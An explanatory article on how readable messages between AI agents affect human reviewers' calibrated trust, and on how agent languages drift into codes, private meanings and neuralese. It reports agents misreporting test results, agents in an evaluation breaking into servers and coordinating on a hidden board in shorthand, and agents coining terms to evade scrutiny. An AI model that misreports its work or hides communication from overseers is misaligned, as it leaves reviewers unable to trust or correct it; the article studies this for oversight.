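# Readable communication between AI agents and human trust: why it matters and how trust is measured

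## What do trust and readable communication mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, choosing actions and sending messages as it goes. Developers increasingly run such agents in teams, where one agent's output becomes another's input and a person sees only some of the messages. That person still has to decide whether to accept the result or spend time checking it. Researchers who study readable communication investigate whether messages that people can understand help them make that decision well. They take their ideas about trust from psychology, organisation studies and philosophy, where the word has a narrower meaning than in conversation.

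Suppose a small company wants its web shop to handle refunds. A planning agent breaks the job into pieces, a coding agent writes the code for each piece, and a testing agent tests it. A human reviewer, who is responsible to the company for what customers experience, receives a report on each piece. She can accept the piece without looking at the code, or check the code first.

Most of the team's messages are not addressed to the reviewer. The planning agent sends the coding agent a specification, and the testing agent sends back an error trace. These are agent-to-agent messages, even if the reviewer can read them in the log. When the testing agent tells her that partial refunds work and all tests pass, it sends an agent-to-human message. An agent-to-agent message succeeds if the receiving agent acts on it correctly, so the task itself does not require plain English. A report to the reviewer,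 however, fails if she cannot use it.

### Seen, understood, faithful

A message is readable only if its intended human reader can correctly recover its meaning. (Much of the literature writes "interpretable" or "legible" for the same property.) The reviewer may have access to the whole log and still be unable to read a line such as "RF3 ok, r4→P, cf. M7", because the agents settled on those abbreviations during the job and nobody explained them to her. If she takes "r4→P" to mean that the fourth rounding test passed, when it means that the agents postponed it, she will feel that she has understood, but the message was not readable to her. Readability also depends on who is reading. A programmer can use an error trace that would mean nothing to the shop's owner.

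A message is faithful if it correctly reports what the agent did, what it knows, or what it based a choice on. A readable message isn't always faithful. Almost anyone can understand "all tests pass," but the testing agent may never have run the tests. A cryptic line in the log can be faithful if it records events exactly. Even a faithful message doesn't guarantee that the code works. If the tests contain a mistake, "all tests pass" can correctly report the result, and customers may still get the wrong refund.

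An agent's report of why it did something is harder to verify than its report of what it did. The reviewer can look up whether the tests ran, but she has only the coding agent's own account of why it chose one payment library over another. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that a fluent rationale may make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when the rationale doesn't identify what the recommendation was based on.

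A report can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, give an example from the linguistics literature. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and Mary answers that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him last night. The testing agent misleads in much the same way if it reports that all 40 tests it ran passed but omits that it skipped the three on currency conversion. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that a speaker who says only what she believes can still be dishonest by giving less information than the exchange requires. By this demanding standard, a faithful report to the reviewer has to include whatever bears on her choice between accepting and checking.

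### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because they expect that party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines, adapts this idea. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability".

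Willingness is an intention, whereas Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. They draw on a model by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Reliance is a behaviour, such as accepting the coding agent's work or leaving it unchecked. Trust and reliance can differ because circumstances also affect what people do. With a release due in an hour, the reviewer may accept code she does not trust. She may also check code she trusts because company policy requires it.

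Mayer and colleagues argue that a person takes a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. So the reviewer might accept a new button colour unread but inspect a change to the payment code, even though she trusts the coding agent equally in both cases. Researchers therefore measure the attitude with rating scales and the behaviour separately, with records of what people do.

Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that some studies equate trust with the probability that developers accept generated code. These include studies by employees of companies that want more people to adopt AI assistants. Baltes and colleagues object that acceptance also depends on time pressure, the task and the likely consequences. An acceptance rate alone therefore can't show whether developers trusted the code or were in a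 hurry. Baltes and colleagues also point out that many developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway.

The definition includes uncertainty and vulnerability because without both, the reviewer doesn't need trust. If she can see at a glance whether each piece of code is right, there is no uncertainty. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill as saying that trust is redundant when somebody can guarantee the outcome. If the code is for a mock-up that no customer will touch, she isn't vulnerable and can accept anything without trusting anyone. Behaviour can also look like trust when it isn't. Mayer and colleagues give the case of an employee who cooperates with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, an experiment participant who clicks "accept" when a wrong click has no consequences reveals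 little about trust in this sense.

A person's trust in an agent is different from the agent's trustworthiness, which is whatever would justify that trust. Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that person finds acceptable). Ability varies by task, so they argue that the question "do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" A coding agent may write sound web forms but careless payment code. Predictability is not enough for trust. In their example, employees can predict perfectly that a boss will punish the bearer of bad news, but they still will not risk telling him anything. Similarly, a testing agent that passes every piece of code is predictable, but its results are useless.

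Trust can be misplaced even when a person has good reasons for it. Baltes and colleagues report that philosophers distinguish justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which matches how trustworthy the other party really is. Forged performance reports can produce trust that is justified but not well-grounded. Six months of clean test reports give the reviewer excellent reason to trust the coding agent, but if those reports were unfaithful, her trust is misplaced even though her reasoning was sound. The more she relies on messages for her evidence, the more it matters that they are faithful.

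### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust in a machine into three bases, which Lee and Moray proposed in 1992. Each roughly corresponds to a basis of trust between people.

| Basis | What the reviewer learns | Counterpart between people | A message that would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the agent does, and how well | Ability | "Of the last 50 pieces I passed, 2 turned out to have faults." |
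| Process | How the agent works | Integrity | "I ran every refund against a copy of the live database." |
| Purpose | What its designers built it for | Benevolence | "I compare code with the plan. I do not look for security holes." |

The third pairing is the loosest because, as Lee and See concede, machines of the kind they reviewed have no intentions of their own, though a machine does embody its designers' intentions. Purpose can still matter early, when a new user has no track record to go on but may have a clear description of what the machine is for. In one experiment they cite, operators who read such a description began with high trust because of it. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several bases and can collapse quickly when it rests on one. A reviewer who knows only that the last 50 pieces went well has little other basis for trust when the fifty-first fails. If she also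 knows how the testing agent works, she may be able to tell whether the failure was a one-off or likely to recur.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Overtrust exceeds the agent's capability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of it. Their review describes harm from both. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators in paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

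Miscalibrated trust can sustain itself. People who distrust a system do not use it, so they see little that could change their minds. People who trust it highly may monitor it less and miss its occasional faults, so their trust keeps growing.

An accurate overall level of trust is also not enough. Suppose the coding agent delivers 100 pieces of work, of which 90 are sound and 10 flawed. A reviewer who correctly expects 90 sound pieces and accepts 90 at random will, on average, let through 9 of the 10 flawed pieces and send back 9 good ones. A second reviewer with the same average trust accepts exactly the 90 sound pieces, so no flawed work reaches customers. Lee and See cover part of this difference with two further terms. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and specificity is how closely it tracks particular functions and moments. For single decisions,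 the corresponding skill is discrimination, meaning how well a person tells an agent's sound outputs from its flawed ones. If readable messages help at all, they would be most useful for discrimination because, unlike a track record, a message can be about the specific piece of work under review.

Designers should therefore follow Lee and See's rule, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Mirsky and colleagues likewise set appropriate reliance "rather than maximum acceptance" as the objective for today's language-based agents, because these agents can produce confident, warm and apparently empathetic text regardless of how competent they are. Surface features also affected trust in older technology. Lee and See cite a finding that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. If a company measured success by how often reviewers accept a coding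 agent's work, it could raise the acceptance rate by making the agent's writing more charming, without any change to the code.

Appropriate reliance includes accepting some pieces unchecked. Let *p* be the probability that a piece is flawed, *L* the hours lost if a flaw reaches customers, and *c* the hours needed for a check that would certainly find it. Checking is worthwhile when *pL* > *c*. If a check takes one hour and a flaw takes 20 hours to repair, the reviewer should check pieces with a 10 percent chance of a flaw (an expected loss of 2 hours) and accept those with a 1 percent chance (0.2 hours). Accepting a piece can be the right decision even if it turns out to be flawed. In practice, checks miss some flaws, and the reviewer has to estimate *p* from what the agents tell her. A message is useful to the extent that it moves her estimate closer to the true probability, whether up or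 down.

A weaker agent can even be preferable if people can better judge how much to trust it. Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from "trustable" automation, which people can trust to the right degree. They suggest that a simpler, less capable algorithm would sometimes serve better than the most capable one, which may be too complicated for anyone to judge. They don't say how often this would be the case.

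### Is "trust" the right word?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting machines. Ryan grants that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But he argues that trust also involves the possibility of betrayal and a belief about the other party's motives, and that AI has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility. He concludes that people rely on AI rather than trust it, and that calling this reliance trust diverts responsibility from the people who build and use the system. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that trust is a relationship between peers and that engineers should make AI accountable enough that nobody needs to trust it.

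Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, consider such accounts too human-centred. They argue that we can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy even if it has no goodwill, and that the answer depends on whether it meets the obligations that come with its function. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations in the required sense. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust in which we stop asking whether a thing will do its job, as a climber stops thinking about the rope.

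Little of the experimental work depends on whether Lee and See or Ryan is right. Lee and See define trust so that it covers machines, and a reader who sides with Ryan can substitute "confidence in the agent" for "trust" and still distinguish attitude from behaviour. Ryan's point about responsibility is harder to set aside, because if the shop refunds a customer twice, the reviewer and her company will have to answer for it, however well the coding agent explained itself.

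## Why should readable messages help people judge AI agents?

The reviewer has to answer for a faulty refund, but she has time to check only some of the code. An agent's messages carry evidence about how it reached a result. If the messages are readable enough for her to understand this evidence, she should be better able to predict where the result will fail. She can then rely on the agent where it is reliable and check its work where it isn't.

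In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) describe a system that answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time, which makes it useless if judged by accuracy alone. If an explanation shows that the system is right more often about some kinds of cases than others, users can anticipate which answers are more likely to be right, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed. For Jacovi and Miller, the whole purpose of trust is to anticipate what a system will do when something is at stake.

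### Three uses for a readable message

In Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), Elias Stengel-Eskin, Simon Kirby and Hale Sirin give three reasons for wanting to understand what agents write to each other: monitorability, interpretability and interoperability. Stengel-Eskin and Kirby lead GlossoGen, a platform for experiments on how AI agents' languages evolve.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute wants monitoring to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. Suppose the coding agent writes to the testing agent, "The currency tests keep failing, so leave them out." A reviewer who reads this can stop the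 release, but if the message is "drop cx, M7" instead, it looks to her like routine shorthand.

Stengel-Eskin and his co-authors cite a real case in which OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents shared their methods on a hidden message board, where they developed shorthand. Even if they had written in plain English, people would have had to find the board before they could read the messages.

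Developers now commonly have a language model review an agent's actions and written reasoning, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Such a monitor might decode shorthand that a human reviewer can't. But if it raises an alarm, the reviewer still has to understand the exchange to decide whether the alarm is justified.

The GlossoGen researchers use "interpretability" to mean that people can work out how the agents arrived at a result. Suppose customers receive one cent too little on partial refunds, and the log shows that the planning agent specified rounding down and the coding agent complied. The reviewer then knows that the fault is in the specification and that she should recheck everything else that follows it.

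Interoperability means that a person can take an agent's place. If the testing agent stalls the evening before a release, a human tester can continue its work only if he can learn from the log which tests ran and what the coding agent promised to fix. Similarly, Mirsky and colleagues argue that when an agent hands a decision to a person, the handover achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide. Being able to take over also affects reliance, because if rejecting the agents' work means starting over, the reviewer has a reason to accept work she doubts.

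### What, why and what next

A readable log can still leave out what the reviewer needs. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), working with the US Army Research Laboratory, set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* what an agent should report to soldiers who supervise robots and planning software. Their model, SAT, adapts Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a changing situation, comprehends what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. The SAT model lists the information a person needs to do the same for the agent.

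| Level | Question | What the agent reports | Example from the testing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is it doing? | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | "I am testing partial refunds. Currency conversion is next." |
| 2 | Why? | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "Partial refunds come first because that code changed most." |
| 3 | What does it expect? | Likely outcomes, the chance of success and its uncertainty | "I expect to finish by four. My tests may not cover refunds in yen." |

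Level 1 lets the reviewer notice that an agent is working on the wrong thing, and Level 2 lets her judge a choice that looks odd. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed map display for an operator directing several unmanned vehicles. The size of each icon shows how soon a vehicle can arrive, and its opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. The operator can quickly see, for example, that the software did not choose the closest vehicle because that vehicle lacked the necessary equipment.

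An agent's reasons can also help an operator spot a bad plan. A later account of the model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), gives the example of an agent that plans around constraints *x*, *y* and *z*. An operator who has seen intelligence reports that the agent lacks may know that *z* is unimportant and tell the agent to ignore it. If the agent had shown her only the finished plan, she might not have realised that *z* had made it worse. Because she has to send her correction to the agent, this version of the model also requires transparency in both directions.

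Level 3 helps people most directly in deciding what to check, but people easily misread probabilities. Chen and colleagues note that a rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, although the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1. They suggest that designers consider ranges or confidence limits instead, but concede that research has not established which display is best.

A message does not need to cover every level. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to raise trust in an unreliable agent.

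### How far one message can move an estimate

Suppose 20 percent of the coding agent's pieces are flawed. The testing agent sometimes reports "tests skipped", and this message accompanies 60 percent of flawed pieces but only 5 percent of sound ones. (Complicated code, for instance, may be both harder to test and more likely to contain mistakes.) Out of 100 pieces, the reviewer can expect these numbers:

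| | Flawed | Sound | Total | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tests skipped" | 12 | 4 | 16 | 75% |
| No such message | 8 | 76 | 84 | 9.5% |
| All pieces | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a piece with the message:

P(flawed, given the message) = (0.60 × 0.20) / (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75

The message is 12 times as common with flawed pieces as with sound ones, so it multiplies the odds of a flaw by 12, from 1 to 4 to 3 to 1, or a 75 percent chance. Its absence lowers the chance to about 9.5 percent. If the message were equally common with flawed and sound pieces, the chance would stay at 20 percent whether or not it appeared. For example, "I checked my work carefully" is uninformative if the agent attaches it to everything.

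A better estimate is useful to the reviewer only if it changes what she does. Suppose a flaw that reaches customers still does harm equivalent to 20 hours of work, but the check that is sure to find it takes three hours instead of one. She should then check any piece with more than a 15 percent chance of a flaw. Without the messages, every piece has a 20 percent chance, so she checks all 100 and spends 300 hours. With them, she checks the 16 pieces marked "tests skipped" (48 hours) and accepts the other 84, of which 8 are flawed (160 hours). The total is 208 hours, which saves 92. However, 8 flawed pieces now reach customers instead of none, which is acceptable only if 20 hours covers the harm each one does.

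### What the argument needs

This saving depends on five conditions. The reviewer has to notice the message in time and understand it. The message has to be faithful and diagnostic, meaning it appears more often with flawed pieces than with sound ones, or the reverse. Reading it must also take less effort than it saves.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that even when every agent's log is legible, working out what the whole system did can burden a human reviewer. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), however, argues that because agents communicate in natural language, people can investigate a group's behaviour by reading the messages and questioning the agents. But questioning them helps only if they answer faithfully. In the experiments of *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), what agents said about who was responsible for a joint decision had little connection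 with how far they had compromised.

Unfaithful reporting can eliminate the whole benefit of readable messages. Suppose the testing agent reports skipping tests only half the times it does so, whether the code is flawed or sound. When "tests skipped" appears, the chance of a flaw is still 75 percent. But the message now appears on only 8 pieces, and 14 of the other 92 are flawed, so the chance of a flaw when it is absent rises from 9.5 to 15.2 percent. A reviewer who doesn't know this and keeps accepting every piece without the message will lose 304 hours per 100 pieces, slightly more than if she ignored the messages and checked everything.

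Whether real explanations are diagnostic is an empirical matter. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 language models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted how each would answer a slightly different question, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that explanations delivered:

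gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The models' explanations produced gains of between 0.11 and 0.37, where 0 means no help and 1 means perfect prediction. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that an agent's own account can contain evidence that an outside observer can't supply. However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predictors into guessing wrong.

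People may extract less from explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict yes-or-no answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When participants saw the model's explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain is about 0.05 by Mayne and colleagues' formula. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that participants could apply to the new question. The sample was small and the tasks differed from Mayne and colleagues', so the two studies' gains aren't strictly comparable.

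Both studies also asked participants to predict what a model would answer, which is slightly different from the reviewer's task of predicting whether the coding agent's work is right. If the agent explains that it always rounds refunds down, she can predict how it will round, but the explanation helps her catch the error only if she knows that the shop should round to the nearest cent.

She must also notice the message in time to prevent damage, and experienced users often don't approve every step. Anthropic studied people using its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, new users let the agent act entirely without step-by-step approval about 20 percent of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40 percent of the time. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in roughly 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent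 for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets this as a sign that they better understand when to step in, but the rates don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. Either way, people who don't approve each step need warnings that stand out while the agent is still working.

Better presentation may not be enough to help people judge an agent's work accurately. In the studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but consequential errors in an agent's wordy record of its work. A new display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but they did not become meaningfully more accurate at judging whether the work was correct. Knowing what to look for may help. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists warning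 signs in agents' exchanges, including ignored corrections, agreement reached too early and confidence without support.

Reading also takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes a difficult task easier to check, but one as hard to follow as the task gives people no new reason to engage. In the refund example, the messages save 92 hours per 100 pieces, so they are worth using only if reading them takes less than about 55 minutes per piece. A short status line takes far less time than that, but the complete log of a long job may take more.

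### Could a track record do the job instead?

People rely on many things without understanding how they work. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, builds on this with a theory of justified belief called computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. The evidence for its reliability comes from outside the algorithm, through performance tests, sound research practice and expert scrutiny. On this view, the refund team's reviewer can accept the coding agent's work without reading the log if the agent has done well in good tests and competent people have examined how its developers built it.

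Durán's main example is a neural network from 2016 that sorted ID photos into criminals and non-criminals, with a reported accuracy of about 95 percent. Durán argues that identifying the facial features behind a classification explains the output but doesn't justify believing that the person is a criminal. The high score doesn't justify that belief either, since developers can tune a system to score well. So Durán judges a system's reliability by whether it meets scientific standards, not by its track record alone.

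The example also supports the case for explanations. A user who learns that the network bases its verdicts only on faces has a good reason to reject them, which she could not have learned from the 95 percent score. Durán acknowledges in a footnote that a defender of explanations could argue this.

Jacovi and Miller accept both routes to trust. They call trust intrinsic when a person understands a system's reasoning and finds that it matches their idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence about behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Someone who doesn't know what good reasoning looks like in a given task cannot gain intrinsic trust, however simple the explanation. The shop's owner might understand the coding agent's explanation of how it prevents double payments and still not know whether the method is sound. It is more useful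 to tell him that two of the agent's last 50 pieces of work failed.

Outside evidence is most useful when tasks are frequent and results are easy to check. If a check takes one hour instead of three, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw exceeds 5 percent, which it does in the example with or without the message. The reviewer should then check every piece whatever the testing agent writes, so its messages save her no time. Similarly, if the shop makes thousands of refunds a day and can automatically compare each one with its bank records, it can measure the error rate directly.

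Rare tasks don't produce enough evidence to show that an agent is reliable. To be 95 percent confident that an agent fails on fewer than 1 in 100 pieces of work, the reviewer must check about 300 pieces and find no failures, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.05. This assumes that the pieces are alike and fail independently. If the shop moves its customer database to a new system once a year, it will never collect such a record for that job.

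Jacovi and Miller point out that extrinsic trust is warranted only if the evaluation cases match those the system will meet later. A thousand correct refunds in euros are weak evidence that an agent will get its first refund in yen right. A message such as "no test covers yen" would alert the reviewer to this gap.

If results are hard to check, people may have no track record to consult. Nobody can count how often the coding agent has written secure code if nobody can tell which code was secure. But messages may not help much here either. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify an answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. That objection is strongest against messages meant to justify a result. A report that "nobody reviewed this for security" doesn't help the reviewer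 verify the code, but it does give her a reason to find someone who can. She gets this warning only if the agent admits the omission.

The two approaches are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a restatement of computational reliabilism, holds that reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" to act on an output, meaning reasons that further evidence can overturn. "Tests skipped" is evidence of that kind. The reviewer in the refund example also relies on a track record. She knows that 20 percent of pieces are flawed, and how often the message accompanies flawed and sound ones, only because someone checked earlier pieces and compared the results with the messages. If the company replaces the coding agent with a new version, those percentages may no longer hold. To find out, she will have to check some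 pieces that carry no warning.

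## Why do agents' messages become unreadable, and what keeps them readable?

In the refund example, the reviewer's savings depended on messages she could understand. But the shop judges its agents by whether refunds work, and agents can often succeed at that without writing anything she can read. They can invent a code, give ordinary words new meanings, or exchange numbers instead of words. Each of these needs a different remedy, and every remedy has drawbacks.

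### Why success alone does not produce human language

Before language models became common, researchers studied emergent communication, in which agents start with no language and develop signals while learning a joint task. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni trained two neural networks to play a referential game, a variant of a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. The sender network receives two photographs, one of them labelled as the target, and sends a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100 to the receiver network. The receiver gets the same photographs in random order and picks one. Both networks earn one point if it picks the target and nothing otherwise.

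The symbols mean nothing at the start. Ten symbols can be paired with ten kinds of object in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and every pairing gets the maximum score as long as both networks use the same one. If the symbols were English words, only one pairing would match the dictionary, and it would score no higher than the others.

The reward doesn't favour a rich vocabulary either. The photographs showed 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. After 50,000 training games, senders with a general-purpose design used only two symbols and still succeeded in 99 percent of test games. Two symbols can be enough because the sender sees both photographs and can compare them. If one symbol means roughly "the more animal-like of the two" and the other means "the less animal-like", the receiver can usually choose correctly without identifying either object. Lazaridou and colleagues found that the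 two symbols roughly separated living from non-living things.

To compare the codes with human concepts, the researchers grouped objects by the symbol the sender used most often for them. They measured purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common human category in their group. A symbol that covers six mammals and four vehicles has a purity of 60 percent. The two-symbol codes scored between 19 and 21 percent. Another sender, designed to compare the photographs feature by feature, used 38 to 58 of the 100 available symbols and scored 41 to 46 percent. Both designs won almost every game, so the success rate did not indicate how human-like the code was.

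Lazaridou and colleagues then tried to make the code more natural. They gave the two networks different photographs of the same kind of thing, such as a Chihuahua for the sender and a Boston terrier for the receiver, so that the networks couldn't rely on details of one picture. This raised purity only slightly, from 41 to 45 percent in one comparison. Training the sender to label images as well, so that it learned the conventional names of objects, raised purity to 70 percent. The researchers then showed people the sender's word and asked which of two images it referred to. Across 298 pairs of images, with ten ratings each, people chose correctly 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so the code had become partly readable.

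*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) also used a two-agent reference game and reported a series of negative results before a positive one. Agents that start from human language can still drift away from it. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes Facebook's negotiating bots of 2017, which began to diverge from human language when both learned from each other. The researchers therefore kept one bot fixed as a model trained on human dialogue, which gave the other an incentive to remain understandable.

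### How language models drift from English

Today's agents mostly run on language models trained on human text, so they write to each other in English or another human language by default. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they keep doing so under pressure.

In the study's main scenario, a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru falls ill on Earth. One agent plays a stranger who can observe its symptoms but knows nothing about its anatomy. The other plays a doctor who has to give instructions from a distance. The Veyru deteriorates if they take too long to communicate, so brief messages help save it. Schmidt Sciences also shows agents developing a language under pressure in the game "Spot the Differences".

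The agents began in plain English and developed new vocabulary and grammar over repeated rounds, although nobody had told them to write in code and they had no reason to hide their meaning. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a news report on the experiments, describes an instruction that shrank from a full sentence to "@D8fB" within several rounds. The receiving agent understood and acted on it.

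The more often agents repeat an instruction, the more words they save by abbreviating it. Suppose the coding agent and the testing agent in the refund team keep exchanging a 20-word instruction. Agreeing on a two-word abbreviation might take 40 words, but each use then saves 18, so by the third use the abbreviation has saved more words than it took to define. The definition appears in the log only once, however, so a reviewer who opens the log at the fiftieth use sees the abbreviation without the explanation.

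Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that agents invented a new language only when they had pressure to be efficient, a strong underlying model, and a "postmortem" stage between rounds in which they could agree on conventions. Only the most capable current models invented languages, but weaker models could learn an existing one, and newcomers could learn it just from seeing it in use. Removing the postmortem stage may therefore prevent a new language from starting, but not stop an established one from spreading to new agents. It would also take away the agents' chance to discuss what went wrong.

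The languages were incomprehensible to people but had a regular structure. They were compositional, meaning that agents built longer messages from parts that each had a meaning. Agents could also form new words from existing parts, much as English speakers form "baker" from "bake". This regularity should make the languages easier to learn for new agents, and perhaps for anyone trying to translate them.

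Some developers encourage such codes on purpose, because every token (a word or part of a word) that a model generates takes time and money. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) describes a method in which models invent compact notations for reasoning, test them, and keep those that repeatedly lead to correct answers with fewer tokens, whether or not people can understand them. These notations drop most of the narrative text but keep details such as variable names, markers for subgoals and tags for verification. They still build on mathematical symbols and abbreviations that the models learned from human text, so a specialist may recognise parts of them.

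Language can also drift when nobody rewards brevity. The start-up Emergence let agents live together in simulated worlds. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reports that agents built on several companies' models, including Claude, Gemini and Grok, began to abbreviate and to use words in new senses without any prompting. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports that the experiment covered eight models over 16 days and that in some worlds up to half of all messages were indecipherable. That figure comes from the most extreme worlds, so it doesn't show how much of a typical team's communication would become unreadable.

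Evidence from Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, suggests that drift isn't inevitable. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) summarises a study of stored posts in which the network's overall language stabilised quickly and showed little sign of progressive adaptation. According to the study, though, agents may use similar words because they are discussing the same events, not because they influence each other. Agents on Moltbook don't repeat one joint task under time pressure, which may explain the contrast with GlossoGen. If so, the refund team is closer to GlossoGen, because its agents repeat similar jobs and pay for every token.

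### Familiar words with private meanings

The reviewer can at least see that she doesn't understand "@D8fB" and ask what it means. But when agents give an ordinary English word a new meaning, nothing warns her that she doesn't understand it.

Agents in one of Emergence's worlds called independent reviewers "cold hands". Those in another said "the ledger remembers" to warn each other that earlier behaviour could still count against them. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes how one agent introduced an expression, others adopted it, and soon all of them used it without explaining it. A reader might guess that "cold hands" is a figure of speech. Agents in another simulated town called a claim a "clean null" if they had properly tested it and found no effect, and a reader is less likely to notice that this phrase has a special meaning.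 One agent then made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool. Baronchelli points out that a reader would need to know what the tool counted as a proper test to interpret that result.

In a controlled experiment by Baronchelli and colleagues, groups of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects that had no features to tell them apart. Agents running on Qwen, a family of Chinese language models, called the objects things like "red" and "green", although they had received no information about colour. In the last 20 rounds of a follow-up with 20 new groups, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63 percent of the time. Agents from different groups did so only 16 percent of the time, even after the researchers matched up the groups' objects to make agreement as high as possible. In these games, "red" was a group's own name for an object, so its English meaning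 would have misled an outside reader.

Baronchelli and colleagues followed newly coined names through 2.56 million messages from simulated worlds and Moltbook, and found that most stayed local while a few came into wider use. About half of the names that spread widely in Moltbook's first fortnight reappeared in April or later. Agents under evaluation also coined names on the unsanctioned message board they used in July 2026.

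Groups can also change their conventions. City St George's, in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, reports an experiment in which small, committed groups of agents shifted a whole population towards a new name. A glossary that was correct last month may therefore be wrong today. Baronchelli thinks the only reliable method is to read the agents' words alongside their actions. For example, if the testing agent calls a refund "settled", the reviewer should check whether the customer had received the money each time the agent used that word.

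### Messages without words

Agents can also communicate without words by passing their internal states to each other directly. This is called latent communication, or often neuralese, a term that researchers proposed in 2017 for the lists of numbers that neural agents had learned to exchange. A language model calculates a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for each token it processes and uses it to choose the next token. The hidden state has room for far more information than a token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most about 17 bits (log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6), while even a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, has hidden states of 1,024 numbers.

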